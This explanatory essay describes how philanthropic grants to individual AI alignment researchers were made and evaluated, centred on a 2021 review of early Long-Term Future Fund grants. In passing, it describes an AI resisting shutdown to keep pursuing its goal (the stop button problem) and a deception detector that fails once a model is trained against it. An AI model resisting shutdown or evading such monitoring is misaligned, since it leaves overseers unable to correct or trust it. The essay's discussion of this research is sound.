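# What individual alignment research grants produced, and how they have been evaluated

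## Grants to individual alignment researchers and how they are judged

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Some researchers experiment on existing models, for example by tracing the computations inside a neural network (interpretability). Others use mathematics to study what almost any goal-directed system would tend to do, or whether different minds would arrive at the same concepts. Much of this work happens at AI companies, universities and nonprofit institutes, but since the late 2010s a few philanthropic funders have also paid people outside any organization to do it.

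An individual grant goes to one person, or to a few people without an organization, and mainly pays for their time. It provides a stipend, usually for three to twelve months, and sometimes money for travel or computing. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that made hundreds of such grants, often aimed to pay about 70% of what the person could earn for similar work in industry. Its managers wanted to save money and discourage people looking for an easy income, without asking other applicants to make huge sacrifices. Grantees also went without the health insurance, office and relative security of a job.

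The grants paid for research, upskilling and communication. *April 2023*, the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists research grants such as $125,000 for three people to investigate why neural networks develop separate modules. A research grant is supposed to produce a finding. Upskilling grants pay people to learn, and the report lists $7,500 for a university course in the mathematics of machine learning and $96,000 for a year of preparing for alignment research. Communication grants pay for explaining the field to others, such as $50,000 for a book on the dangers of advanced AI for general readers and $23,544 for Daniel Filan to make twelve more episodes of AXRP, a podcast of interviews with researchers. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, backed the podcast because she thought researchers reveal their motives, and how sure they are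 of their conclusions, better when they talk informally than in papers. Many grants were for both study and research, which makes them harder to judge, since a missing paper is a disappointment in a research grant but normal in an upskilling grant.

### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 as part of EA Funds, a set of charitable funds run by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. By the time it closed in August 2026, it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or roughly $43,000 per grant, according to EA Funds. It paid out more than a third of that money, $12.16 million in 327 grants, during the sixteen months that Bergal and colleagues covered. It accepted 37.4% of all applications and half of those that passed a first screening. Some of the larger sums went to organizations and programs,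 including $316,000 for SERI MATS (later MATS), which pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, writes that the fund began with a broad concern for the long-term future and came to work mostly on AI risk. It relied on part-time managers who spent most of their working lives doing the kind of work they funded. Parikh also says that grants that were legally complex for the charity housing the fund, including grants to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time.

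Manifund, an online funding platform, lets individual experts make grants on their own. In regranting, as Manifund explained when it launched its program in 2023, a donor gives budgets to "regrantors", who choose the grants. For 2025, each regrantor had at least $100,000, mainly for grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to early-stage projects. The money can arrive within a week. Many regrantors are working researchers, such as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. By mid-2026, Manifund's *Where regrantors give* put the program's total at $5.1 million, in 331 grants to 201 projects, chosen by 22 regrantors. Here too, a good part of the money went to organizations.

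The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", is much larger. It collects and evaluates applications, and wealthy donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, pay for the grants it recommends. Evaluators state how valuable each further dollar to each applicant would be, donors state how much they trust each evaluator, and software combines the two into recommended amounts. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million for that year's round, about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of that as funding for AI. The main round of 2026 came to $63.64 million.

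Hardly any of this money goes directly to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cannot recommend money for an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money on the researcher's behalf. The fund's 2025 list includes, for example, $258,000 for work led by John Wentworth, hosted by the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, and $202,000 for work led by James Payor through another charity. The Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund were more realistic options for someone with an idea but no track record or host.

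### Four meanings of success

After a grant ends, the easiest thing to check is whether the grantee did the work and finished the project, which a final report or a phone call will usually settle. Finding out whether the grantee published anything takes an afternoon of searching. It is harder to tell whether other people used the result, because use can take years to appear and a paper may cite the result only as background. The funders gave the money to make a catastrophe caused by AI less likely, and nobody can directly observe whether a grant did that. The effect depends on what developers will do with systems that may not exist yet, and on what they would have done without the grant.

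Take an invented grant. A funder pays a recent mathematics graduate $40,000 for six months to build a test of whether language models accept correction. She writes 500 scripted situations in which a user tells a model to stop halfway through a task, runs four models through them, and posts a clear write-up with all the code. She has done the work and published it. But within a few months new models pass all 500 cases, and a company releases a bigger test that the major developers adopt. Nobody runs hers. Two years later no developer has trained, tested or held back a model any differently because of it. An evaluator who looks for promised work and public results will count this grant a success, and one who asks about use and risk will find nothing. (If the six months got her a job where she later did something important, the funder has made a good upskilling grant by accident.)

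Success at one level neither requires success at the previous level nor guarantees it at the next. A researcher might talk a company's safety team out of a bad plan in conversation, without publishing anything. Other researchers might widely adopt a published technique without reducing the risk, and they might even increase it if the technique mostly helps companies build more capable systems.

Before funding a project, fund managers sometimes judged separately how likely it was to succeed and whether success would reduce risk. Thomas Larsen, one of the managers who wrote up grants in the report by Bergal and colleagues, did this for a request for $167,480 from four people. They wanted to extend a method that searches a language model's internal activity for a direction corresponding to the truth of a statement. Larsen thought that even success would improve monitoring only slightly, because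 the detector would stop working once developers trained a model against it. Larsen backed the grant anyway, partly because the team had strong references and partly because better detection of deception might help people argue for a halt before things went too far.

### What the grant changed

A grant may not have caused the influence that an evaluator documents. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the same project, the grant mostly freed that funder's money for something else. If the grantee would otherwise have taken a job at a safety organization, the work they would have done there has to be subtracted from the grant's impact. If a second team was about to find the same result, the grant only made it available a few months earlier.

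Funders do try to allow for this. Manifund steers its regrantors toward people in their own networks whom the big foundations have not noticed. Its staff were less excited about a grant from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, to MATS than about grants to the people Hubinger mentored there, who had less money and less visibility. Parikh ran into the same problem when Conjecture, an AI safety company, asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $72,827 to hold a workshop in Japan. An organization with its own money has a reason to request funding for its most attractive project and spend what it saves on a worse one. Parikh treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have looked, partly for this reason and partly out of unease about giving the company more influence. Parikh did not claim that the figure was especially reliable.

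It is often easier to picture what an unaffiliated person would have done without a grant. EA Funds points out that applicants who cannot get money in time may start a PhD or take a secure job instead. A grant therefore plausibly changes what the recipient does, but this does not show whether the change is for the better.

### Hits, and good bets that lose

Most of these funders expected most of their grants to achieve little. Hits-based giving means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the rest. It makes sense if the value of projects has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few cases hold most of the total. Wealth is distributed this way, since one billionaire can own more than everyone else in the room, whereas the tallest person in a crowd adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height.

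A hypothetical example shows why a funder might accept many failures. Suppose a fund spends $4 million on a hundred grants of $40,000 each. Ninety-nine of them each produce $20,000 worth of good, half their cost, and one produces $10 million. The total is $11.98 million, about three times what the fund spent. Without that one grant, the fund would have lost about half its money. EA Funds expects roughly this pattern from early-stage grants, writing that "what pays for the portfolio is the occasional home run."

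Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* goes further and argues that, because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of a whole program. The arithmetic is right, since one success in the example is enough to put the fund ahead, whatever the other ninety-nine grants produced. But this conclusion depends on whether the project was really worth $10 million and whether the grant caused it. If the project was worth only $1 million, or would have found another backer within a month, the fund lost money. An evaluator who defends a program by its hits therefore has to assess use, risk and the counterfactual more carefully for those few grants than for any of the others, and these are the hardest things to measure.

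Under hits-based giving, a project's result is also an unreliable guide to whether the funding decision was good. Someone who pays $1 for a one-in-ten chance of $20 has made a good bet, but will usually lose the dollar. A grantmaker who turns down a project with poor prospects has decided well even if the project later succeeds with someone else's money. A failed grant is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment. This is fair to grantmakers but also convenient for them, since a funder who always expected most grants to fail can explain away any particular failure.

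In notes on two grants, Linchuan Zhang is unusually open about the difference between judging a grant when it is made and judging it afterwards. One grant paid $200,000 to three people for four months to build Manifold Markets, a site where users bet play money on future events. (Manifund later grew out of it.) Zhang felt shaky about recommending it in early 2022 and really good about it later, but was more confused by June 2023. The team was doing as well as expected or somewhat better, but much of the money in effective altruism had disappeared, and $200,000 had become a lot to spend. The other grant was for advice on how the United States regulates prediction markets. Zhang could not say how happy to be with the outcome, but wrote, "I continue to believe it's a good grant ex-ante", meaning judged on what could be known beforehand.

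The shortage of money that troubled Zhang led the fund to raise its bar for everyone at the end of 2022. Bergal estimated that 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year would have failed the new bar. The grants were no worse than before, but the same money could now do more elsewhere. An evaluator who applies the later bar to the earlier grants will therefore count some decisions as mistakes that were not mistakes at the time.

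To judge a decision, an outsider needs to know what the grantmaker knew and expected. Manifund publishes project descriptions and regrantors' comments, some only a sentence or two long. The Long-Term Future Fund's report gives longer reasons for about fifteen of its 327 grants. Most of the others have a line stating the purpose, amount and date. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

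## The 2021 review of 23 early Long-Term Future Fund grants

In June 2021, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed what grants from two of the fund's early rounds had produced. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, who worked with Sempere on forecasting, suggested the idea. They were exploring how to evaluate more projects in effective altruism, and the fund's grants seemed a good place to start because each was a clearly separate project that had already passed a fairly high bar. They also wanted to know how much an outsider could find out without asking many people. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar.

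Sempere and Gooen had both received grants from the fund. Its payout report *November 2020* (2020), from seven months before the review, lists $41,337 for Sempere to do a year of independent research, partly with Gooen. Gooen had received two grants, totaling $90,000, in the rounds that Sempere reviewed. Sempere left out five grants, totaling $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The published version does not identify these five. Sempere also did not judge people who had shared personal information without knowing that an evaluation might follow.

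### The verdicts

The grants in the fund's first two rounds had gone mostly to established organizations, with little explanation. A new team, including Oliver Habryka, then began to make more speculative grants and publish its reasons. Sempere chose that team's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds because those grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

For each grant, Sempere briefly searched Google and two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, where people in alignment and effective altruism publish much of their work. The aim was to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. Sempere then sorted the 23 grants into five groups.

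| Verdict | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | | $803,650 | |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. Excluding the six grants that Sempere could not judge, the success rate is 65% (11 of 17). The true rate is between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six succeeded. Measured by money, the range is 41% to 76%.

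Sempere described the outcome as "a 30 to 40% success rate" and found it intuitively disappointing, though possibly a sign that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. This rate is hard to match to the table. Grants that met or beat expectations received 41% of the money, which is close. Six of the seventeen grants with a verdict (35%) did better than expected, which also fits. But a grant that does as well as its funder expected is normally considered a success, and by that standard the rate is at least 48%.

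The unknown grants were larger than the others on average, possibly because of a single grant. In April 2019 the fund gave $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Given the totals, this grant must be either one of the unknowns or one of the five grants that Sempere left out. If it was one of the unknowns, the other five unknowns averaged about $27,600, slightly less than the $30,300 average for grants with a verdict.

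### How many were for alignment research by individuals

These percentages apply only loosely to individual alignment researchers, because the two rounds paid for very little of their work. The fund's payout reports, *November 2018* (2018) and *April 2019* (2019), list 26 grants, which fall roughly into these kinds:

| Purpose | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for organizations | 5 | $300,000 | 31% |
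| Forecasting platforms and tools | 4 | $187,000 | 19% |
| Events, training camps and community building | 7 | $174,650 | 18% |
| Other research by individuals, such as AI strategy and psychology | 4 | $140,000 | 14% |
| Technical alignment research by individuals | 4 | $120,000 | 12% |
| Videos about alignment | 1 | $39,000 | 4% |
| Upskilling | 1 | $10,000 | 1% |
| Total | 26 | $970,650 | |

(Sempere's own total, with the five excluded grants, is $28,000 higher. The fund had recommended a grant of exactly that size, for copies of a novel to give to winners of mathematics olympiads, and a private donor paid for it instead. The counts still differ by one.)

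So at most four of the 23 grants Sempere reviewed, or 17%, were for an individual's technical work on alignment. All four were $30,000 grants from the April round. One went to Alex Turner, then a PhD student, who was trying to limit the side effects of an AI system's actions. The other three were for what the fund called deconfusion research, which tries to clarify the basic concepts of AI safety. One grantee drew on biology to study how complex systems survive a changing environment. Another wanted to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally, and the third was looking for the basic elements that make up hierarchies of abstract concepts.

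Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the deconfusion grants, gave almost the same reasons for each in *April 2019*: the research directions were promising, and Zhu learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the applicant. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, were to assess the quality of the work. That may well be a better test than a web search, since a few specialists can recognize progress on a conceptual problem long before there is a paper. But an outsider like Sempere can't find such an assessment if it stays private.

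The table does not show how the four did. When a reader asked which kinds of grant had gone well, Sempere answered that individuals had done better than organizations, though there were few organizations. Conferences and workshops had generally taken place. Sempere said that most individuals pursuing a research direction had done visibly well. Those who did poorly seemed to have had vaguer plans, although some people with vague plans had also succeeded. Sempere was working from the fund's write-ups, not the applications, and suspected that a plan might look vaguer once it had failed. These remarks are mildly encouraging about research grants in general, but they come from a comment thread and cover only a handful of people, some of whom were not working on alignment.

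### Grants that left little trace

The six grants with very little information shouldn't be counted as failures. Sempere was at first inclined to assume that a grantee who left no trace online had not succeeded, but he changed his mind after following up on some of the grants. Several had led to work that was unpublished, hard to find, or hard for an outsider to make sense of.

In the forum thread *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community*, Sempere and readers argued about how much a lack of public information should count against a grant. One reader thought that if a quick search finds nothing, the responsible conclusion is that the outcome is unknown, even when a successful project would obviously have left something to see. Someone with a grant to write a book, for example, might have fallen ill or taken a promising job that left no time for writing. Sempere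 disagreed, arguing that finding nothing is evidence of failure because most projects that fail do so without an announcement, whereas a large share of successes get a post.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 grants succeed, and that 80% of the successes but only 40% of the failures leave something online. Someone searching online would find 40 successes and 20 failures, and would report a success rate of 67% when the true rate is 50%. Of the 40 grants that left nothing online, only ten succeeded, so a grant with no online trace has a 25% chance of being a success, compared with 50% for a grant picked at random.

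The 65% success rate for Sempere's seventeen judged grants is probably also too high. If a quarter of the other six grants succeeded, as in the example, the rate for all 23 would be about 54%. The real proportions could be quite different, but failures are unlikely to be easier to find online than successes.

The reader who had objected agreed with the logic but worried about how to write about a named person, where "I'm not sure what happened" seemed fairer than "the grant probably failed". The reader was happy to be blunter about a whole round. If seven grants out of ten left no information, the reader thought, most of them had probably not worked out, even though one could not say so about any particular grant. That seems right, and it means an evaluator can be fairly confident about a fund while knowing almost nothing about most of its grantees.

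### The two assessments that Sempere published

A private version of the review gives the evidence and a verdict for each grantee. Sempere showed it to some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful. *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community* (Sempere, 2021) lists five options for what to make public, from everything to only the summary. The public version contains the summary and two examples, one about a fairly public figure and one about a person whom Sempere asked for permission.

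Most of the reasons for holding back the rest concerned the researchers themselves. Those who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a public verdict could lead others to treat them poorly, even though most had probably taken a reasonable risk that didn't work out. The verdicts were also fairly speculative, and a mistake would hurt the researcher far more than it would mislead everyone else. Someone in the thread added that routine public reviews might scare off applicants, especially from a fund that backs speculative projects.

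These are good reasons for secrecy, but both published examples are successes, so readers have never seen what Sempere counted as a failure.

Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, received $39,000 in April 2019. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. The cost was 7 cents per view, assuming the fund made one such grant a year.

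That figure is a little low. Nine videos with 107,000 views each make 963,000 views, and two grants of $39,000 would come to 8.1 cents per view. In fact the second grant was larger. According to *September 2020* (2020), the fund gave Miles another $60,000, which brings the total to $99,000 and the cost to 10.3 cents. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on the website Patreon, so the fund cannot take all the credit for the views. With two years of that money included, everyone together paid about 12.8 cents per view. (Some of the second grant probably paid for later videos, which would lower the figure again.)

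None of this changes the verdict, since Sempere would have considered even 30 cents cheap. Sempere also wrote that it matters more whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly. When renewing the grant in *September 2020*, Habryka wrote that it would not be surprising if more than 15% of the people who had come across alignment in the past year had done so through Miles's channel. Habryka also saw at least a 5% chance that it was bad for the field to grow at that time. A former manager of the fund later put Miles on a short list of "great" grants in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The people who chose the grant and the outsider who checked it therefore agree, but they could observe only the videos' audience, not whether the videos had these larger effects.

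The other example is Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow where people interested in rationality and effective altruism held events. The fund gave Kocherga's organizer, Vyacheslav Matyukhin, $50,000. Matyukhin told Sempere that the grant had kept the hub open until 2020, when it became financially independent. By 2021 it had moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere found this hard to check without being Russian, and judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

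The grant does seem to have helped the hub survive, because another of the EA Funds had already turned it down. But Matyukhin had hoped the hub would grow into a working model for new communities around the world, according to the application in *April 2019*. It was already drawing about 100 people a week when the fund made the grant, and Sempere thought the case for its impact was about as strong in 2021 as it had been at the start. "As successful as expected" therefore seems to have meant that the hub had survived and was doing roughly what it had done before.

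Matyukhin later wrote that the project was "mostly dead" after the war in Ukraine began and Matyukhin left the country. The organizers eventually closed the remaining chats and archived the website. Grantmakers in 2019 could not be blamed for failing to foresee this, and Sempere's verdict was reasonable at the time. Still, someone who repeated the review a few years later could easily have put the grant in a different row of the table.

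### Objections from readers

One reader asked whether the verdicts referred to the fund's expectations when it made each grant, the expectations Sempere would have had at that time, or Sempere's expectations of donations in effective altruism generally. Sempere replied that the good done per dollar would be the ideal measure, but that it was impractical for grants in such different fields. Sempere had instead judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's write-up, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

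This makes each grant easier to judge, but it also makes the verdicts harder to add up. A workshop that takes place as planned gets the same mark as a research project that answers its question, even if one of them matters a hundred times more. Another commenter pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the value without the table showing it, and that Sempere could even have marked that grant as a disappointment.

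The results are weak evidence that the fund judged its grantees' chances about right, even though, leaving aside the unknowns, six grants did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse. The reader who asked about expectations thought that these results made the fund look good, but the write-ups mostly describe hopes and worries without giving odds of success, and Sempere had to work out afterwards what would have counted as expected. Testing the accuracy of a grantmaker's expectations requires forecasts that the grantmaker wrote down before the results came in.

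Another complaint was that a success rate is not very informative without another funder's to compare it with. Readers could not see the failures, so they could not tell how strict Sempere had been, and nobody had done the same exercise for Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the other EA Funds. One of the people behind the project answered that it was an early attempt at this kind of evaluation, for others to build on, and was not meant to help donors choose between funds. In a comparison based on web searches, a funder that mostly supports established organizations would probably do well simply because organizations have websites and staff who announce things.

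Commenters also doubted that the fund's record in 2018 was good evidence about the fund in 2021, and Sempere added a note to that effect to the review. The doubt is strongest for alignment research. *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) lists the five people who made the grants in the first of the two rounds: Zhu, Habryka, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw and Matt Wage. Zhu, who was behind three of the four individual alignment grants, left in early 2020. The fund then brought in Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal because it wanted managers with a strong background in AI safety and strategy to examine alignment applications more carefully.

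The change was gradual, and Habryka, Toner and Wage were all still writing up grants in November 2020. But the fund was growing fast. It spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, according to *May 2021* (2021). Most of its individual alignment grants came after the rounds that Sempere studied, and other people chose many of them.

### Grantees with a record

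The most useful finding for a grantmaker is probably that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do "significantly better" than the rest. Sempere took this to suggest a model in which people pursue a direction for free, show that they are good at it, and get paid later. A commenter who had read the private version made a similar observation, and added that having produced something valuable before was what counted, rather than seeming prestigious. The commenter found few of the verdicts surprising, and thought that anyone who followed the two forums closely could have guessed most of them from the list of names.

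Sempere published no numbers for this, and with 23 grants the difference could easily be due to chance. The method may also exaggerate it. Someone who already has a blog or channel will probably post new work there, where a quick search will find it, while a newcomer's equally good work may be in a private document.

Even if the pattern is real, it does not show that a fund should mainly back people with a track record. Miles already had an audience and some income from it, and might have kept making videos without the grant, if more slowly. Newcomers are less likely to succeed, but when they do, their success has more often depended on the grant. Sempere acknowledged that the model has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it excludes people who cannot afford to work unpaid until a funder notices them, whom small grants to individuals were partly meant to reach.

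## Grants with little to show, and the fund's own evaluations

Nobody seems to have repeated Sempere's evaluation for the hundreds of grants the Long-Term Future Fund made after 2019. Most public evidence about grants that went badly is anecdotal, and one much-discussed anecdote is about a video game.

In July 2022 the fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a game about the stop button problem. An AI system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The game was supposed to explain this to the general public and to people in science and engineering. Almost two years later, a critic on the EA Forum searched for the game and found no mention of it outside the fund's own records. The company's only release was a city-building simulator from 2020, which it had since stopped developing.

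The critic doubted that even a finished game would have been worth the money. Miles had already explained the stop button problem in two YouTube videos in 2017, and $100,000 could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations. The critic also reported finding many other disappointing grants, some of them worse, including grants to online creators who made barely any content, people who needed a lot of money to change careers, and independent researchers whose proposals had not led to any published papers.

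For alignment research, the missing papers are the most relevant complaint, but the critic did not list or count the researchers, and chose the game as the example because the grantee was a company, not a person. Even an accurate list of failures would be hard to interpret without knowing how many grants succeeded. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported making about 250 grants in 2022, worth about $10 million. Even if 80% of them had succeeded, that year alone would have produced 50 failures. "No published papers" is also a harsh test in a field where much of the work appears as forum posts and a paper may come out long after the grant money has run out.

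Caleb Parikh, who led the fund by then, asked the critic for any record of these cases, to check them against the grantees' own progress reports. Parikh thought that a large mismatch might mean the fund should do more to explain why its grants were valuable. (It could also mean that the progress reports were too rosy.)

### Bad luck or bad judgment

Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the application, replied that the developer didn't seem to have done much with the money, which made the grant bad in retrospect, although the game might still come out. Habryka probably wouldn't have made the grant again, but considered such a result normal for almost any early-stage project of this kind. At market salaries, $100,000 pays a competent software engineer for two to five months. Habryka had spent many years of engineering time at Lightcone Infrastructure on efforts that came to nothing, and thought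 the successes had more than made up for them. The fund had also made the grant when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had supplied part of that money, collapsed a few months later.

One reader complained that a fund that can excuse any failure in this way will never learn from its mistakes. Another commenter argued, more usefully, that it is hard to predict whether a game will be popular or change anyone's mind, but whether it will exist at all shouldn't be much of a gamble. Hits-based giving is a good reason to tolerate a career change that doesn't work out, or research that finds nothing. It is a weaker excuse when a grantee never delivers the product the fund paid for, and several such cases would suggest that the fund wasn't vetting people well enough.

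Something similar holds for research grants. A researcher can't promise to solve a problem but can promise to write up what they tried. Unless there is a good reason for secrecy, an evaluator could fairly count a missing write-up as a failure, even when they wouldn't fault the researcher for having no result.

Even if the game had come out, the fund would have had trouble judging it. Commenters compared it with the paperclips game, a popular browser game in which the player is an AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. That game conveyed the ideas faithfully and drew more than 450,000 players in its first eleven days, but well-informed people still disagreed about whether it had achieved anything. One commenter knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of it, and took this as a reason to expect little from such games in general. Habryka knew of several people who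 had come across safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. He suggested that a proper survey could measure its effect.

### Progress reports and refunds

Parikh said in the same discussion that grantees signed an agreement on what the money was for and sent a progress report every six months, which the fund used when they reapplied. The fund had not paid Lone Pine Games in stages. For a similar grant in 2024, Parikh would have tried to tie payments to concrete criteria, but working these out with an applicant could easily double the time it took to evaluate an application.

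This would be even harder for research. A developer can agree to show a playable version after three months, but a researcher who discovers by then that an idea doesn't work ought to drop it, and payments tied to the original plan would penalize them for doing so.

The agreements often allowed the fund to reclaim money if progress was unsatisfactory. Parikh was nervous about doing so unless both sides had agreed beforehand on what satisfactory progress meant, but was much more comfortable reclaiming money that a grantee had spent on something else. As a compromise, a commenter proposed that the fund ask for its money back if the grantee had neither produced anything nor worked a reasonable number of hours. For the game, a reasonable number might have been a little under half a year of full-time work. Parikh believed that the developer had worked the hours promised.

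Parikh's impression was that people whose projects failed had worked too much rather than too little, compared with people in normal jobs of similar pay or difficulty. Grantees who felt they had underperformed often asked, unprompted, whether they should return money. Parikh could judge this better than any outsider, but the evidence came largely from the grantees, who had a reason to describe their efforts generously because they might want another grant.

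### Why outsiders see less than the fund did

The progress reports were private, and for some grants the public could not see who had received the money. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the 52 grantees who wanted no public report received a little over a tenth of what the fund paid out. For the next eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues count 13 such grantees, who received $529,819 in total, and another 25, who received $790,251 and whose grants are listed publicly without their names. Outsiders can read what an anonymous grant was for but can't look up what the recipient did next.

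According to one of the managers, most applicants who wanted privacy did not want their ties to effective altruism widely known, and those early in their careers had some reason to be careful. Few wanted it because their work was dangerous to publish. The great majority of the anonymous grants were for $30,000 or less. Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the later report, had nevertheless come to like anonymous grants slightly less. Zhang suspected that some people asked for anonymity only because a public funding source can be annoying, which is understandable but leaves everyone else knowing less. At least one other manager disagreed.

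Privacy can also hide successes. Zhang thought the fund's most valuable biosecurity grant of the year might have been $17,000 for an anonymous researcher to study the security of new biotechnology. Parikh regretted that the fund's most notable advocacy grants were private. Sempere found very little about 26% of the early grants, which was at least weak evidence that they had failed, but finding nothing is hardly evidence of failure when a grantee has asked for secrecy.

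Study grants pose a different problem, because a student may learn a great deal and still produce nothing that outsiders can find. The fund gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 toward a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, where he worked on technical research to support AI governance. Some managers were skeptical of his proposed research but did not think this was critical, because the grant was mainly for building skills and a career. Mukobi later reported several new publications and offers from four of six PhD programs. He also finished in March instead of June, so he did not need all the money. Someone searching online could have found the publications, but probably not the PhD offers or the unspent money.

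Negative results can be visible if someone writes them up. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing power to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. His team found that they do not automatically do so. Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, tend to favor personas resembling internet text over answers that follow the instructions. The team published a paper and a benchmark, which makes this look like a good grant for the money.

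But a researcher who spends six months on an idea that never reaches an experiment has much less to publish. Other researchers may hold back a result because it could help companies build more capable systems. The fund's managers often found it hard to decide whether to fund alignment work with this side effect.

### Scores without forecasts

The fund's one tool for checking its own judgment was the score managers gave each grant, from −5 to +5, with zero meaning no impact and negative numbers meaning harm. One failed project can't show that its score was wrong, but the results of a few hundred scored grants are better evidence of whether the scores were accurate. If grants rated +4 turned out no better on average than those rated +2, the scores would not be a useful guide to results.

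In an early question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, a reader asked whether the managers forecast the results of their grants, as Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had begun to do by 2016. Habryka said they did not, though they sometimes noted informally what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea. Habryka had tried forecasting at LessWrong, where writing a useful set of questions took at least five to ten hours. Getting five rather disagreeable people to agree on the wording also took a lot of time, and the fund made far too many small grants for that.

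The reader pointed out that the managers didn't need to agree, because each could forecast on whichever questions seemed sensible. Another participant suggested asking whether the manager would still be very excited about the grant in one, two or ten years. This takes seconds, but managers would be judging their own decisions, and people tend to find reasons to stay pleased with those. A third proposal avoided this problem by having managers predict whether a trusted outsider who was likely to know the project anyway would rate it at least 7 out of 10 a year later. One manager wanted to make quick forecasts for about half of the grants, but the fund does not seem to have published any.

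One manager suggested using the scores to learn whether the fund should prefer grants that everyone mildly liked or back anything that one manager was excited about, by checking how past grants with widely differing scores had turned out. Zhang and colleagues explain that by 2024 the fund's policy was to lean toward funding a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, on the theory that picking grants by enthusiasm would produce more big successes than picking them by consensus.

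They illustrate the policy with a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintained about fifteen websites and other projects for the field. The lead evaluator strongly supported the grant, but two managers who had looked at it closely thought it fell below the bar, partly because the group was working on so many things at once. The grant passed on a vote. The theory is plausible, but the report supports it with an argument, not with the test the manager had proposed, which was to compare old scores with results.

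### The evaluations that the fund planned

Asya Bergal, who stepped down as chair in August 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had fairly little insight into the fund's operations. Around the same time, a reader of the fund's latest payout report asked how many people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years later. Another grantmaker also wanted to know, because it would affect how often to recommend that path.

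A manager answered that retrospective evaluations were under way and would look at upskilling grants in particular. Quick internal checks suggested that these grants often helped people get into good work sooner, and the manager hoped to share data within a few months. The fund wanted outside groups to do most of the evaluating to reduce bias, but these would probably be groups within effective altruism, because they would understand the results. The manager thought there was little long-term evidence yet, as the fund had been making these grants for only a year or two. Readers then pointed to an upskilling grant from early 2019, and the manager promised to pass the older cases on to the evaluators.

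The results had still not appeared by the spring of 2024. Parikh wrote that the fund had commissioned some evaluation work but was "unhappy with the results", and that finding a better solution should probably be a priority for the rest of the year. Parikh did not say who had done the work, what they had found or what was wrong with it. A funder's dissatisfaction with an unpublished evaluation is hard to interpret, though the most natural reading is that the work was not good enough. If the fund had published the evaluation along with its objections, readers could have judged for themselves.

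Good evaluators for this work are scarce. Impartial outsiders may be unable to tell a promising result from an empty one, while the people who can are often friends, colleagues or competitors of the grantees and tend to be busy with their own research. The fund's managers were also short of time. One was sad about the lack of public retrospectives and would have made them a top priority with more time.

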